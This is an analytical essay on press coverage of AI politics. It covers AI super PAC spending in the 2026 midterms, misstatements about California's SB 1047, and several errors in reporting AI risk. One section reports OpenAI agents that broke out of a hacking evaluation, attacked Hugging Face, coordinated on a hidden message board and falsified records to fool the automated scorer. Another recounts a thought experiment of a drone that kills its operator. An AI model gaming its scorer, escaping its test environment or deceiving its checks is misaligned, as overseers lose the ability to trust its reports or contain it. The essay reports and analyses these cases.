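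Direct comparisons of the two campaigns rest mostly on the impressions of people who watched both. Beth Simone Noveck, who directs a center for social change at Northeastern University, told Birnbaum and Allison of Bloomberg in June 2026 that this was "the first AI election from a substantive perspective". She is probably right about the presidential race, though California had already fought over SB 1047 in 2024. Fakes also continued in 2026. The same Bloomberg story described an AI-made ad that showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, singing in a dress.

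The AI super PACs also had a model in the 2024 campaign. The cryptocurrency industry spent $133 million on congressional races that year, by Birnbaum and Allison's figures, and its ads mostly avoided the subject of cryptocurrency. Its main target, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost, which could serve as a warning to other politicians.

### The two networks and what they spent

Leading the Future, which favors light federal rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. It has an arm for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. That December, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, had set up Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name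 its donors, is at the center of Public First. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) explained that the nonprofit has ties to three super PACs, which must name their donors.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| From the AI company itself | OpenAI says it gave nothing | $40 million from Anthropic, which may not go towards electing candidates |
| From the company's leaders | $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife | $1 million from Dario Amodei |
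| Other donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each | Largely undisclosed |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit. A tracker run by the technology writer Molly White gives a lower total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. It covers only federal races, so it would leave out spending such as the ads for Byron Donalds in Florida's race for governor.

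Headlines often used the much larger amount that donors had promised. In the spring of 2026, TheBlaze's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* put $200 million "on the line", apparently by adding the $140 million that Leading the Future had announced to the $50 million that Public First had pledged. Birnbaum and Allison reported pledges of $275 million, but also the $44.5 million already spent on federal primaries. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter financial rules, included a table in *Big Tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* that listed Leading the Future as having raised $75.1 million, about half of what it had announced. Americans for Financial Reform also complained that these PACs often boast to the media about their war chests. Boasting makes sense if the PACs' main purpose is to frighten legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs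 a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". A newspaper that reports the promised total as money already spent helps send that signal.

The biggest fight was over New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for AI developers. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target, and later spent over $8 million against him. Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $15 million supporting him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* listed two smaller groups on his side, Dream NYC ($2.5 million) and one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen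 ($3.3 million). On 23 June Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by about 39 percent to 35.

After that, both networks largely withdrew from contested races. Sledge calculated on 29 October that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million related to Bores, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He warned that a late surge in spending was still possible, and one followed. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law.

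### The same events in six outlets

The stories below illustrate how some outlets told these events, but they are too few to represent the press as a whole. TheBlaze's story is the earliest. The Los Angeles Times published its account on 21 June, two days before the New York primary. NPR previewed the vote a day later in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, which its member station WKAR carried. Birnbaum and Allison wrote in the week of the result. The Next Web, a technology site, ran two stories by the same reporter. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) appeared on 9 July, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) appeared two days after the midterms.

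| Story | Who opposes whom | Why someone wins, loses or retreats |
|---|---|---|
| TheBlaze, spring | A pro-AI super PAC against a sceptical public and a smaller rival | Public scepticism may be the super PAC's biggest hurdle |
| Los Angeles Times, 21 June | A network linked to OpenAI against one linked to Anthropic | A losing candidate blames the money |
| WKAR (NPR), 22 June | OpenAI's investors against Anthropic | The ads seem mainly to have raised Bores's profile |
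| Birnbaum and Allison (Bloomberg), June | Tech billionaires against resentful voters, and OpenAI against Anthropic in New York | Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg |
| Stan (The Next Web), 9 July | AI companies against state lawmakers | No result to explain yet |
| Sledge (The Intercept), 29 October | The AI industry, both networks included, against the public | Public anger drove the networks out of contested races |
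| Stan (The Next Web), 5 November | Two camps of AI money | Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline" |

The coverage differs most in where it places Anthropic's side. The June stories treat it as one of two opponents, while Sledge treats it as part of an industry that the public has come to dislike. Both views are defensible, since the networks disagree about regulation but both rely largely on tech money. Stan's July headline, which said AI companies "want one thing", a national framework that overrides state laws, is harder to defend. Anthropic has paid a group to oppose overriding those laws unless Congress replaces them with adequate safeguards. The summary under the headline did acknowledge that the industry "is not monolithic".

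Explanations of the results also vary in quality. The Los Angeles Times story circulated under a headline beginning "I got crushed", including in the News Times reprint, *AI giants are funding ad wars in races across the country* (2026). The quote is from Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after his opponent got $877,000 in ads from Leading the Future's side. The ads may have lost him votes, but so large a defeat probably had other causes too, and a losing candidate has reason to blame the ads. Birnbaum and Allison gave a more ordinary explanation for the New York result, that the favourite won. They also disclosed that the man who gave Lasher's side $10 million had founded their employer.

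Sledge's explanation for the retreat comes from campaign finance and industry observers and is plausible, but Leading the Future had a different one. The group considered primaries a better use of money because ads can make a candidate known there, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. A few million dollars also counts for less in November. The Republicans' main Senate super PAC alone spent more than $558 million.

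Only some of these stories explain what Bores's law does. NPR explained in a clause that companies must report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, and the Los Angeles Times did much the same. Birnbaum and Allison introduced Bores as the man behind "tougher AI safety legislation". Stan's November story called him a co-author of the RAISE Act without explaining what the act does. TheBlaze mentioned neither the law nor the two companies, and wrongly listed Bores among the candidates that Leading the Future supports.

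Other outlets hardly treated the race as an AI story. The summary of Strauss's (2026) *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*, written for a Jewish news service, stressed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had stayed on the sidelines. *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*, in the neighbourhood paper Our Town Downtown, attributed Lasher's victory to the backing of the Democratic establishment and cast him as the candidate who would restore confidence in the party. NPR had called the contest a "proxy war" over AI, but its takeaways two days later, after the vote, began with Mamdani's victories and how progressive the party wants to be. Those takeaways, which the New York station WNYC carried as *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026), treated big tech as one theme among several. Both NPR accounts could be fair,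 but they would give readers very different ideas of what Manhattan had voted on.

### "OpenAI's super PAC" and "Anthropic's super PAC"

Rogelberg's headline in Fortune described "Anthropic and OpenAI" as waging the proxy war. Lasher spoke of "the two big AI companies" on the night he won. This shorthand is convenient because most readers have heard of the companies and few have heard of the networks, but it is inaccurate about both sides, in different ways.

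OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future, but OpenAI denies that the company did. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* stated that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that the company neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". Gizmodo treated this statement largely as a sign of embarrassment, under the headline *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

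The newsletter Obsolete, a harsh critic of the company, collected the case against the denial. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policy that led to Leading the Future. WIRED had reported that he helped set it up. Lehane answers that he is not involved in its daily decisions. A Washington policy strategist said that congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's wishes as what "OpenAI wants". And in June the director of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text to a reporter, which the company again denied. (Leading the Future has its own denial to maintain. It blamed an outside vendor, since dismissed, for using Acutus, the site with the invented reporter.)

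None of this shows a payment from OpenAI, but it suggests that Leading the Future may be closer to the company than the phrase "personal capacity" implies. Obsolete also quotes the Times reporter Teddy Schleifer, who thinks that executives' personal gifts let a company disown the money or take credit for it, whichever suits the company.

Two things count against equating the network with OpenAI. The company's policy has moved away from the network's. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and promised continued support for state legislation until Congress acts. OpenAI's staff are also divided. Employees pressed Lehane about the network at a meeting in May, according to an article reproduced by the Center for Political Accountability (2026), and some donated to the other side. The Los Angeles Times found that Dream NYC, the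 smaller group that supported Bores, got its largest gifts from two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Their support for the same group fits poorly with the idea of a proxy war between their employers.

Anthropic, by contrast, gave money as a company, announcing $20 million for Public First Action in February and another $20 million in July. It states that neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. The title of Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, which continues "despite what everyone thought", indicates that many reporters had assumed otherwise. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later mistakenly called Public First Action a super PAC and reported that half of its donations had come from Anthropic. The group is a nonprofit, and the ads came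 from super PACs linked to it.

The restriction may matter less than it seems. If Anthropic pays for a group's policy work and public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on ads. Outsiders can't tell how much this happened, because Public First Action does not publish its donors. Transformer, whose publisher is close to the safety position, criticized this in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The public knows more about Leading the Future's funding than about its rival's. Anthropic also has an ordinary political committee, AnthroPAC, which may donate to candidates and is funded by employees, who can each give at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Reporters could fairly call that committee "Anthropic's PAC".

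Reporters could use more accurate phrases that are not much longer, such as "a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund" and "a network that gets money from Anthropic for its policy work". NPR came close with "super PACs tied to investors in ChatGPT maker OpenAI". The wording matters because Fortune's figure of $27 million, for example, included nearly $6 million from Larsen's group and Dream NYC, neither of which belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic.

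### Reading the results as a verdict on AI

An election result shows what voters think about AI only if they had AI in mind, and the Los Angeles Times found that both super PAC networks largely avoided mentioning it in their ads. Public First's side praised Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah by quoting Trump's endorsement. Another AI-funded ad commended Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. Leading the Future's first ad in Texas, for Chris Gober, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology only in connection with investment and the race with China. The Texas Tribune (2026) credited that ad campaign, which cost about $372,000, with helping him win his nomination. Even if it did, his win is not clear evidence of his voters' views on AI, because the ad presented him as a Trump conservative.

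New York was the exception, because ads on both sides discussed AI regulation. But Leading the Future also attacked Bores over his former job at the software company Palantir and over help from the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Lasher supported regulation too and promised to back a national moratorium on building data centers, so voters who wanted stricter rules had two leading candidates to choose from.

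Reporters have drawn different conclusions from this race. In November 2025, when Bores was gaining attention as the industry's first target, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the super PAC had picked an opponent "and missed". After Bores lost, Axios concluded in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that candidates who support AI safety were "far from silenced". NDTV Profit wrote in November that his defeat might be Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement, while Sledge had suggested that the race forced the industry to step back.

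Betting odds do not resolve the disagreement. Transformer reported that Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent on the day before the vote. Lasher's chances also rose, from 61 to 68 percent. Their combined chances went from 71 to 99 percent as traders mostly ruled out the other candidates, so some of Bores's gain would probably have come without the attacks. Transformer concluded that AI was not yet a winning issue but that opposing the industry might not be catastrophic for a candidate.

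The November results raised the same difficulty nationally. Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* described a "repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors", while Popular Information's *Pretend I'm on the ballot* interpreted the results as a repudiation of Trump. The Straits Times' *US midterms* carried a headline about money hitting a "voter wall", but it also mentioned the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party. Graham's loss, in a state Trump had won by 18 points, is the hardest to explain by AI money. Democrats also took Senate seats from Republicans in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, all states Trump had won by double digits, as The Nation's *8 Takeaways from Progressives' Biggest Night in a Generation* reported. A swing of that size would have endangered her even without an AI super PAC's involvement.

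Local measures on the same ballots were better evidence of what voters thought than the candidate races, because people voted on data centers directly. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 such measures. These results are strong evidence of opinion about data centers in those places, but little evidence of opinion about preemption or catastrophic risk.

Win rates are a weaker guide, because safe seats raised Leading the Future's rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) measured the same effect for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake's spokesman claimed 86 winners in 93 races, about 92 percent. White separated the races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The gap between Leading the Future's 85 percent and Public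 First's 59 percent therefore probably reflects how each network chose its races more than whose ideas voters preferred. NDTV Profit's headline was about gains by "AI safety advocates", while Stan's was about a lost bet by "AI super PACs". Both were accurate, because NDTV Profit counted certain newly elected lawmakers and Stan chose the most expensive general election race.

### Why the money is news

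The first argument for covering AI policy as an election contest is that such coverage can show voters who is paying for campaign ads. People in Utah and Oregon saw ads about Trump or drug prices from groups with names like American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC. Only a reporter who looked up the filings could tell them that the AI industry was paying. A story about what Public First wants in federal law would have been more educational, but it would not have told them who paid for the ads.

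Campaign money can also affect policy without changing an election result. Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator who ran for Congress, told Birnbaum and Allison that he thought Leading the Future had spent over $1.4 million on his opponent, Jesse Jackson Jr., because Peters had introduced bills to regulate the AI industry. He described a "chilling effect" on state and local politicians. Voters there need to know about that pressure, whoever wins. The evidence that it worked is weak, because Jackson lost, and Peters and 51 other senators voted in May for a bill requiring outside audits of AI developers. But coverage of the threat may partly explain why it failed.

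Reporting on donors also had a traceable effect on one of them, because it made his giving known to employees who objected to it. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's employees pushed back so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman dropped his promised second donation.

It is unclear how well the game frame serves readers in other countries. British law caps what parties and outside groups may spend on a national campaign, so a contest like the one in Manhattan could hardly happen there, and British reporters might find it easier to cover the AI dispute through ministers' proposals.

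American reporters can cover both the money in an election and the law at issue. In December 2025, Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* named Leading the Future's donors and quoted its new ad, which claimed that Bores's law would "crush innovation" and "cost New York jobs". It then explained the bill that the legislature had passed. The bill would require AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, and make sure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses. Readers who had seen the ad could tell from this explanation that the bill would not apply to small start-ups, a fact the ad left out.

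## Documented errors in reporting AI risks and AI laws

Popular Information could check Leading the Future's ad against the public text of the RAISE Act, and readers can check news stories in the same way. A report counts as a documented error here if a primary text, such as a bill or a survey's own results, contradicts it, if the outlet corrected it, or if a study measured the mistake. If the text allows more than one reading, the claim is a disputed characterisation, and at least one well-known complaint about AI coverage belongs in that group. Mistakes about laws and numbers are easier to document than mistakes about the danger of AI, because no document can settle whether a predicted catastrophe will happen. The cases below were easy to check, so they show how errors arise but not how common they are or which side they affect more.

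### SB 1047 and its changing text

California's SB 1047 is a good test case because both sides described it at length and its provisions are public. But its text kept changing, so a claim that was right in June could be wrong by September. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and as startups joined the opposition that spring he promised further changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The table compares the bill before its final amendments with California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that lawmakers passed at the end of August. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on additional data.

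| | Summer 2024 | Version passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million | The same |
| Fine-tuned versions of those models | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, with no minimum cost | The same, but only if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care |
| Models that a developer must be able to shut down | Any covered model, and modified copies that the developer controls | Only models and copies that the developer controls |
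| Lying to the state about compliance | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |

### The claim about jail

In June 2024 the startup accelerator Y Combinator organized a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* printed the claim with Wiener's reply that it was "categorically false". The bill did include a criminal penalty, because developers would have had to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explained that under California law people commit perjury only if they knowingly state something false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury.

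The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the bill's loudest opponents, did not defend the strong claim that people could be jailed for failing to foresee misuse. In a letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. It argued instead that executives would have to swear to guesses, such as how much harm a model might cause, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk. A reasonable person could accept that prediction, but it is a much weaker claim than the one about jail.

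*'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico newsletter, reported in June that people had "parroted" the stronger claim across the internet, and quoted Wiener's reply: "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison". Wiener also overstated his case. Until August, an executive who knowingly lied in the certificate could have gone to prison, though prosecutors rarely win perjury cases. His denial suggested that startups had made up a criminal penalty that was really in the bill. His letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), was more exact. Brookings quotes its sentence "Good faith mistakes are not perjury."

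Lawmakers then removed the perjury clause, which had given the jail claim its weak basis. The clause was still in the bill when Pirate Wires (2024) listed criminal penalties among the critics' objections on 13 August, but the same sentence would have been wrong by the end of the month. Brookings published its check on 27 September, two days before Newsom's veto. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, correctly called the jail claim "flatly untrue". That doesn't show that the founders who signed the letter were lying, since many may have trusted Y Combinator's account of the bill.

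Opponents also claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings infers that the misreading probably helped persuade lawmakers to replace this requirement with "reasonable care", an older legal standard that likely demands less.

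### Which companies the bill covered

Supporters of SB 1047 also misstated which models it covered. The website page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said the requirements applied only to models costing more than $100 million. So did the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis meant "to set the record straight". But the committee's summary of the bill, a page later, includes fine-tuned versions of the largest models, with a minimum amount of computing and no minimum cost. That minimum was 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, and less as computing gets cheaper. The final text set the minimum for fine-tuning at $10 million. The claim was therefore wrong about fine-tuning in both versions of the bill, and it made startups' worries look more baseless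 than they were.

The opponents' version was further from the bill's text. a16z was correct that fine-tuning had no minimum cost, but it added that practically anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with at least the stated amount of computing, so a small firm that made minor changes would have had no duties. a16z also argued that startups routinely passed the $100 million threshold, noting that several had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted the computing cost of training one model, not a company's funding. Brookings judged that the claim about small businesses was potentially the most widespread misrepresentation.

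A journalist could have satisfied both sides with the accurate phrase "models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt".

In an article of 15 August, The Nation (2024) wrongly stated in its own voice that SB 1047 "applies to anybody doing business in California", as a reason to doubt that AI companies would leave the state. The bill's requirements for developers contain no such rule, and they define a developer by whether it trains a model, wherever the training happens. Two weeks earlier, a16z had argued that the bill required no link to California and therefore reached unconstitutionally beyond the state's borders.

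The mistake doesn't invalidate the magazine's argument, because a law with no such limit would be even harder to escape by moving. But the error hid one of the opponents' better legal points from readers. The Nation's sentence resembles Wiener's argument, which a16z was disputing in its letter, so the magazine may have mistaken his interpretation for a clause of the bill.

### Liability and the shutdown switch

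Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece on a16z's website, claimed that the bill made developers "legally liable for the downstream use or modification of their models". In August, House Science Committee Democrats made much the same claim in a letter to Wiener and concluded that developers would stop releasing open models. Nothing shows that the letter relied on a16z, but the claim no longer looked like an investor's argument when it came from members of Congress.

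It was partly right. An original developer would have stayed responsible for copies that other people had modified cheaply. Under the 16 May version, as Brookings acknowledges, someone could even have altered another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. But both sentences omit the bill's limits. The final bill covered mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million from certain causes, or comparably grave harm, and liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. If someone had used a modified model to defraud a few pensioners, SB 1047 would not have made the original developer liable.

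Fei-Fei Li's warning that the shutdown requirement would kill open models is disputed because the summer text was inconsistent. In its analysis, the committee had told the open-source community to "rest easy", saying developers only needed to be able to shut down models they controlled. In the committee's summary, however, "controlled by a developer" applies to modified copies and not to the original model. For this reason Brookings, which otherwise criticised opponents harshly, called Li's case "more ambiguous".

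The August amendments added the missing words for original models too, so Li's warning was defensible when she made it but out of date a few weeks later. In October, Kohler and Klaus (2024) reached a similar view of the early bill in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. They thought the bill used unfamiliar legal language that could have had far-reaching effects on open models.

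Some of the opponents' other claims were forecasts, which no one can check against a bill's text. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) accurately attributed to Google the view that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Because the bill was vetoed, that forecast can't be tested. Attribution is less helpful when the claim is about what a bill requires. Fortune (2024) relayed Wiener's comparison of the fight to the one between the Jets and Sharks, the gangs in *West Side Story*. Readers who see the jail claim only as part of a fight between two sides can't tell that the definition of perjury settles it.

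### A super PAC on the wrong side

In a spring 2026 article on AI money in the midterms, TheBlaze wrongly reported, citing the news site NOTUS, that Leading the Future was "also supporting" Alex Bores's run for Congress. The network was trying to defeat him, as WKAR reported.

TheBlaze may have misread NOTUS, or NOTUS may have made the mistake. A reporter could easily mistake "spending on the Bores race" for "supporting Bores", because the network did support most of the candidates it spent money on. A copy of the article from April 2026 has no correction. It also says the super PAC took about a year and a half to raise its $140 million, although the group launched only in August 2025.

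The mistake was small, but it mattered to voters. Someone in Manhattan who read that Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, was backing Bores, when it was opposing him, might have mistrusted his support for regulation. To readers elsewhere, the mistake made the super PAC look willing to support a candidate who had written the kind of law it was formed to oppose.

### The drone that killed nobody

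In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. In the simulation, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which kept it from earning points. After the trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

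In early June, news outlets around the world repeated the story. Vice reported in its headline that a drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, which the Air Force had never tested. The society added his explanation to its summary, and Vice rewrote its headline to say he had misspoken.

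Most reporters had correctly quoted an official in charge of the subject. Either he made the mistake or it was introduced in the written summary of his talk. Still, a reporter who called the Air Force before publishing would probably have learned that there was no test. The story hurt the acceleration side because it presented a scenario that supporters of AI safety had long imagined as something a military computer had already done.

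Hamilton also maintained that the outcome was plausible. AI systems can earn rewards in ways their designers did not intend, so the thought experiment illustrates a real problem, but it isn't evidence that the problem occurred in a drone.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin published an essay in the New York Times about the dangers of AI. They wrote that half of the more than 700 leading researchers who answered a 2022 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", from future AI. Others shortened this to the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone.

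The survey came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and the numbers behind the claim are easy to work through:

- AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences in 2021.
- Of these, 738 replied, or 17 percent.
- The software gave each person only some of the questions. About 160 people answered the one behind the claim.
- The median answer was 10 percent, so about 80 people gave that figure or a higher one.

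These 80 people are about 2 percent of those invited. Critics of the claim often cite only that figure, which is also misleading. The software chose at random who got the question, so the 160 answers are a fair sample of the 738 respondents, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The larger problem is that 83 percent of the invited researchers never replied. If half of the respondents gave 10 percent or more and all the nonrespondents would have given less, the share among all invited researchers would be about 9 percent. If all the nonrespondents would have given at least 10 percent, it would be 91 percent. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much.

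The short version also overstates what the respondents feared. The question was about extinction or severe disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and disempowerment could mean that people survive but no longer run their own affairs. Another random group answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and its median was only 5 percent. Losing control of AI is just one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader one. Chance or the vivid wording probably raised the first figure.

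Reports can also leave out the assumption behind a survey result. The survey asked most respondents how good or bad the long-run effect of human-level AI would be, *assuming that such AI will exist one day*, and 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Using this figure as the chance that AI will end humanity drops the assumption. That makes little difference for researchers who are sure that human-level AI will come, but a big one for those who doubt it.

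So the claim was inaccurate, but not wildly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a check of it in the spring of 2023, after it had spread through talks and articles. AI Impacts then repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers, and between 38 and 51 percent gave a 10 percent chance or more, depending on the question, so "half" is at the top of the range. Like the drone story, the short version hurt the acceleration side by making its members appear to dismiss the settled view of their own field.

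### The headlines about Hugging Face

OpenAI was the source for the first accounts of why its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported, in what it called preliminary findings, that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions" for ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems it was using to measure their skills.

Reporters and commentators turned this into a story about an exam. Kahn and Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026), attributed the account to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reported that the models went after the answers. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) said they did it to cheat "by stealing the answers". Android Authority wrote that they had "decided to steal the test results".

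Five weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a different account. The three researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. Many agents had received unsolvable problems. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of finding one another on an improvised message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any problem.

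They already had the answers before the attack began. But they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring software would also read the record of their actions and fail them if they had not found the flag in the intended way. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not actually turned on such a check, so the generated flags would have passed.

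The headline claim that the models were trying to cheat is therefore correct, but the claim that they were trying to steal the answers is wrong, at least as the main motive. Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their evidence is still better than what OpenAI had published in July, because they could read more than a thousand transcripts.

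Forlini (2026), one of the original reporters, published the correction on 26 August in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, telling Fortune's readers that METR and Redwood disagreed with the usual media account. In late November the July article still had no note about this, so someone who finds it through a search will read the old explanation. The July article also reported that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face to disclose it. According to Forlini's later article, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

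Other headlines described the software as if it had a human character. Capacity's *OpenAI AI model “lies and cheats” during test to exploit Hugging Face* (2026) is the plainest example, and Nolan's *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) is milder. "Lies" suggests that the models set out to deceive people. Some agents did falsify parts of their own records, but in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the written reasoning was about tricking the automated scorer, not humans. "Went rogue" is fair in that the agents left the test environment without permission, but it can suggest rebellion, when they were trying to get a passing score by forbidden means.

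Such language was uncommon in the routine coverage that Nguyen and Wischnewski coded, and avoiding it altogether would be difficult. Wijk and colleagues themselves write that agents were "interested" in something or "believed" it, but they print the reasoning on which they base those words, so readers can judge whether the words fit.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported "thousands" of agents on the secret message board, while Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200. Axios may have confused the number on the board with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in the experiments, or it may have had other information.

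### Six kinds of error

| Kind of error | Case | Whom it disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed fact | Leading the Future "supporting" Bores | Safety side |
| Missing scope | SB 1047 covering only models over $100 million | Acceleration side |
| Missing scope | Developers liable for any downstream misuse | Safety side |
| Advocate's claim given as a provision | Jail for failing to foresee misuse | Safety side |
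| Advocate's claim given as a provision (probably) | SB 1047 applying to anyone doing business in California | Acceleration side |
| Probability without its sample | "Half of AI researchers" | Acceleration side |
| Forecast without its condition | A thought experiment about a drone reported as a test | Acceleration side |
| Human motives given to software | A model that "lies and cheats" | Probably both |

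The last entry could hurt either side. Calling AI a liar makes it sound malicious, which is bad for people who want to build it faster. But saying it stole exam answers makes it sound like a naughty student, which is less alarming than the hundreds of agents that investigators found cooperating to deceive the system checking them.

Most of these errors came from omitting a few words from a sentence that was true or nearly true. The omissions were "what if" from the drone story, "or severe disempowerment" from the survey, and the fine-tuning clause from the supporters' summary of SB 1047. Editors often shorten sentences, especially for headlines, but the short version usually came from someone with a reason to prefer it, such as a venture capital firm or a campaign website. A reporter who copied it also copied that source's choice of what to leave out.

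## What the coverage does to audiences

A headline that drops half of a survey question matters politically only if it changes what readers believe. Researchers have mostly tested this by showing people headlines or short articles about AI and asking them questions immediately afterwards. These experiments usually found small or moderate effects on opinion. A Dutch team instead compared people's opinions over most of a year with what their usual newspapers had printed, and found no effect. All of these studies looked at coverage of AI's dangers and benefits, not stories about bills, super PACs or calls to slow AI development.

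### Extinction headlines and present harms

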